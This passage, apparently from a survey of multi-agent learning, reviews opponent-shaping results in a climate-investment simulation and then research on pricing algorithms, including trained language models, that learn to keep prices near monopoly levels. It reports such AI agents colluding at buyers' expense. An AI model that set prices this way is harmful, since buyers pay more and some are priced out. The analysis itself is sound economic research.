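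*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to an existing simulation of investment under climate risk. Five companies decide each year, for a century, how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk. Three investors choose which companies to fund. The original simulation turned out to pose little dilemma. Even investors who cared almost only about the companies' environmental scores made little difference to the outcome.

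Mitigation creates a social dilemma only if it is moderately effective. If a dollar spent on mitigation does very little, it is wasted even from the standpoint of the companies as a group. If it does a great deal, each company will spend it out of self-interest. In between, mitigation pays off for the group but not for the company that funds it. The researchers made mitigation 70 times as effective to bring the simulation into this range.

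In the altered simulation, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and spread investment more evenly. It also did better than agents that tried to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. Those agents failed to find the best plan once there were more than two companies and two investors, probably because each agent's effect on such a large total was too hard to pick out.

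These results are weaker evidence for reciprocity than they appear. The selfish PPO companies spent *more* on mitigation than the Advantage Alignment companies, with no greater reduction in the final risk. Their problem was wasteful, uncoordinated spending, whereas the dilemma predicts free-riding. The Advantage Alignment companies also shared one set of parameters, which makes coordination easier, while the PPO companies did not. (The researchers used the set-up that worked best for each method.)

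Duque and colleagues' own explanation also suggests that something other than retaliation produced the cooperation. Early in training, an agent's returns rise faster than its estimates of them, so its past advantages look positive. The added term then rewards it for helping others, whatever they have done. This bias fades as the estimates catch up, but by then the agents may have settled into cooperation. Playing them against a selfish opponent would be a stricter test of whether they also learned to retaliate.

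### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

All of these methods treat cooperation between the players as the goal. For two competing sellers, cooperating means keeping prices high, defecting means undercutting the other seller, and the usual payoffs can represent profits. A seller that commits to Tit-for-Tat gives its rival a reason to keep prices high, by the same argument that makes Tit-for-Tat attractive elsewhere.

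*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) treats the choice of a pricing algorithm as a commitment of this kind. The leading seller's best commitment would be to charge the monopoly price and punish a follower that did not. But prices can also rise without threats. The paper proves that if the leader commits to a no-regret learning algorithm and the follower chooses the most profitable reply, prices end up close to the monopoly level and both sellers benefit, even if the follower's algorithm does not respond to the leader's prices.

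This is consistent with the earlier result that a no-regret learner nearly always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A no-regret seller with only two available prices charges the low one because it is dominant. When many prices are available, however, a seller's best price depends on what its rival charges, and a follower that keeps its prices high can induce the leader to raise its own.

A firm can also commit by choosing an algorithm that learns slowly. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), two firms choose how fast their algorithms will adjust, knowing that prices must eventually fall to the competitive level. Each firm's choice affects its rival's prices as they fall, so firms can use it to influence how long buyers pay more than the competitive price.

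*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) also trained language models to set prices against a fixed Tit-for-Tat seller, which cut its price only after the model did. Because the model never had to punish such a rival, the researchers added another that usually charged the monopoly price but often cut it by 10–25%. The models could have stopped these cuts for ten periods at a time by starting a price war, which would have raised their profits by about 5%. Instead they learned to match each cut. Matching pays off immediately, while a price war loses money at first and pays off only by preventing later cuts. The models rarely started price wars, so they had little chance to learn their value. A follower that learns to cooperate with a reciprocating leader has therefore not necessarily learned to enforce high prices itself.

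A seller that matches a rival's price cut is not necessarily punishing it. Trained Q-learners often cut their prices after a rival does and later return to high prices, which resembles Tit-for-Tat. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) also tested raising the rival's price towards the monopoly level, and the learners reacted in the same way, even though there was no undercutting to punish. Their return to high prices has a simpler explanation. Once learning stops, each pair of last prices determines the next pair, and there are only 225 possible pairs, so the sellers must eventually enter a repeating cycle. The same study also ran 2,048 trained learners against each of nine scripted sellers, including a grim trigger seller, and found less collusion with these fixed opponents.

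*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reaches a different conclusion for another learning method. It found a pattern of reward and punishment in every run it kept, but it had dropped the runs in which undercutting was profitable. Only about 20% of the dropped runs showed the pattern, always too weakly to deter undercutting. Selecting runs where undercutting fails makes punishment more likely to appear in them. The finding therefore shows that algorithms can learn to deter a rival, but it is weaker evidence of how often they do. Raising the rival's price in the kept runs would be a useful further check.

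A firm can buy an algorithm that already follows such a rule instead of waiting for its own to learn it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) offered participants in an experiment an algorithm that had settled on win-stay, lose-shift, with the monopoly price as cooperation and the competitive price as punishment. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites growing evidence that pricing algorithms can raise prices in real markets.

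This cooperation has the same payoff structure for the sellers as the kind that preserves apples or keeps a river clean, but it harms people outside the game. When both sellers move from low to high prices, their combined profit rises from 2 to 6. Buyers lose more than the 4 points the sellers gain, because they pay the extra profit and some of them stop buying. Tucker's two suspects also harm an outsider when they cooperate, because they do so by withholding evidence.

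Choosing a welfare function therefore means deciding whose payoffs to include, as well as how to divide the gains. An amTFT seller that learned its cooperative policy from the two sellers' summed profits would treat a price cut as a defection and punish it. If the sum also included buyers' losses, the same training would produce a policy of low prices, but the sellers would have little reason to adopt it. Keeping prices down is therefore mostly a job for outsiders such as competition authorities. They can't always detect the problem by looking for threats, because prices can stay high without threats.
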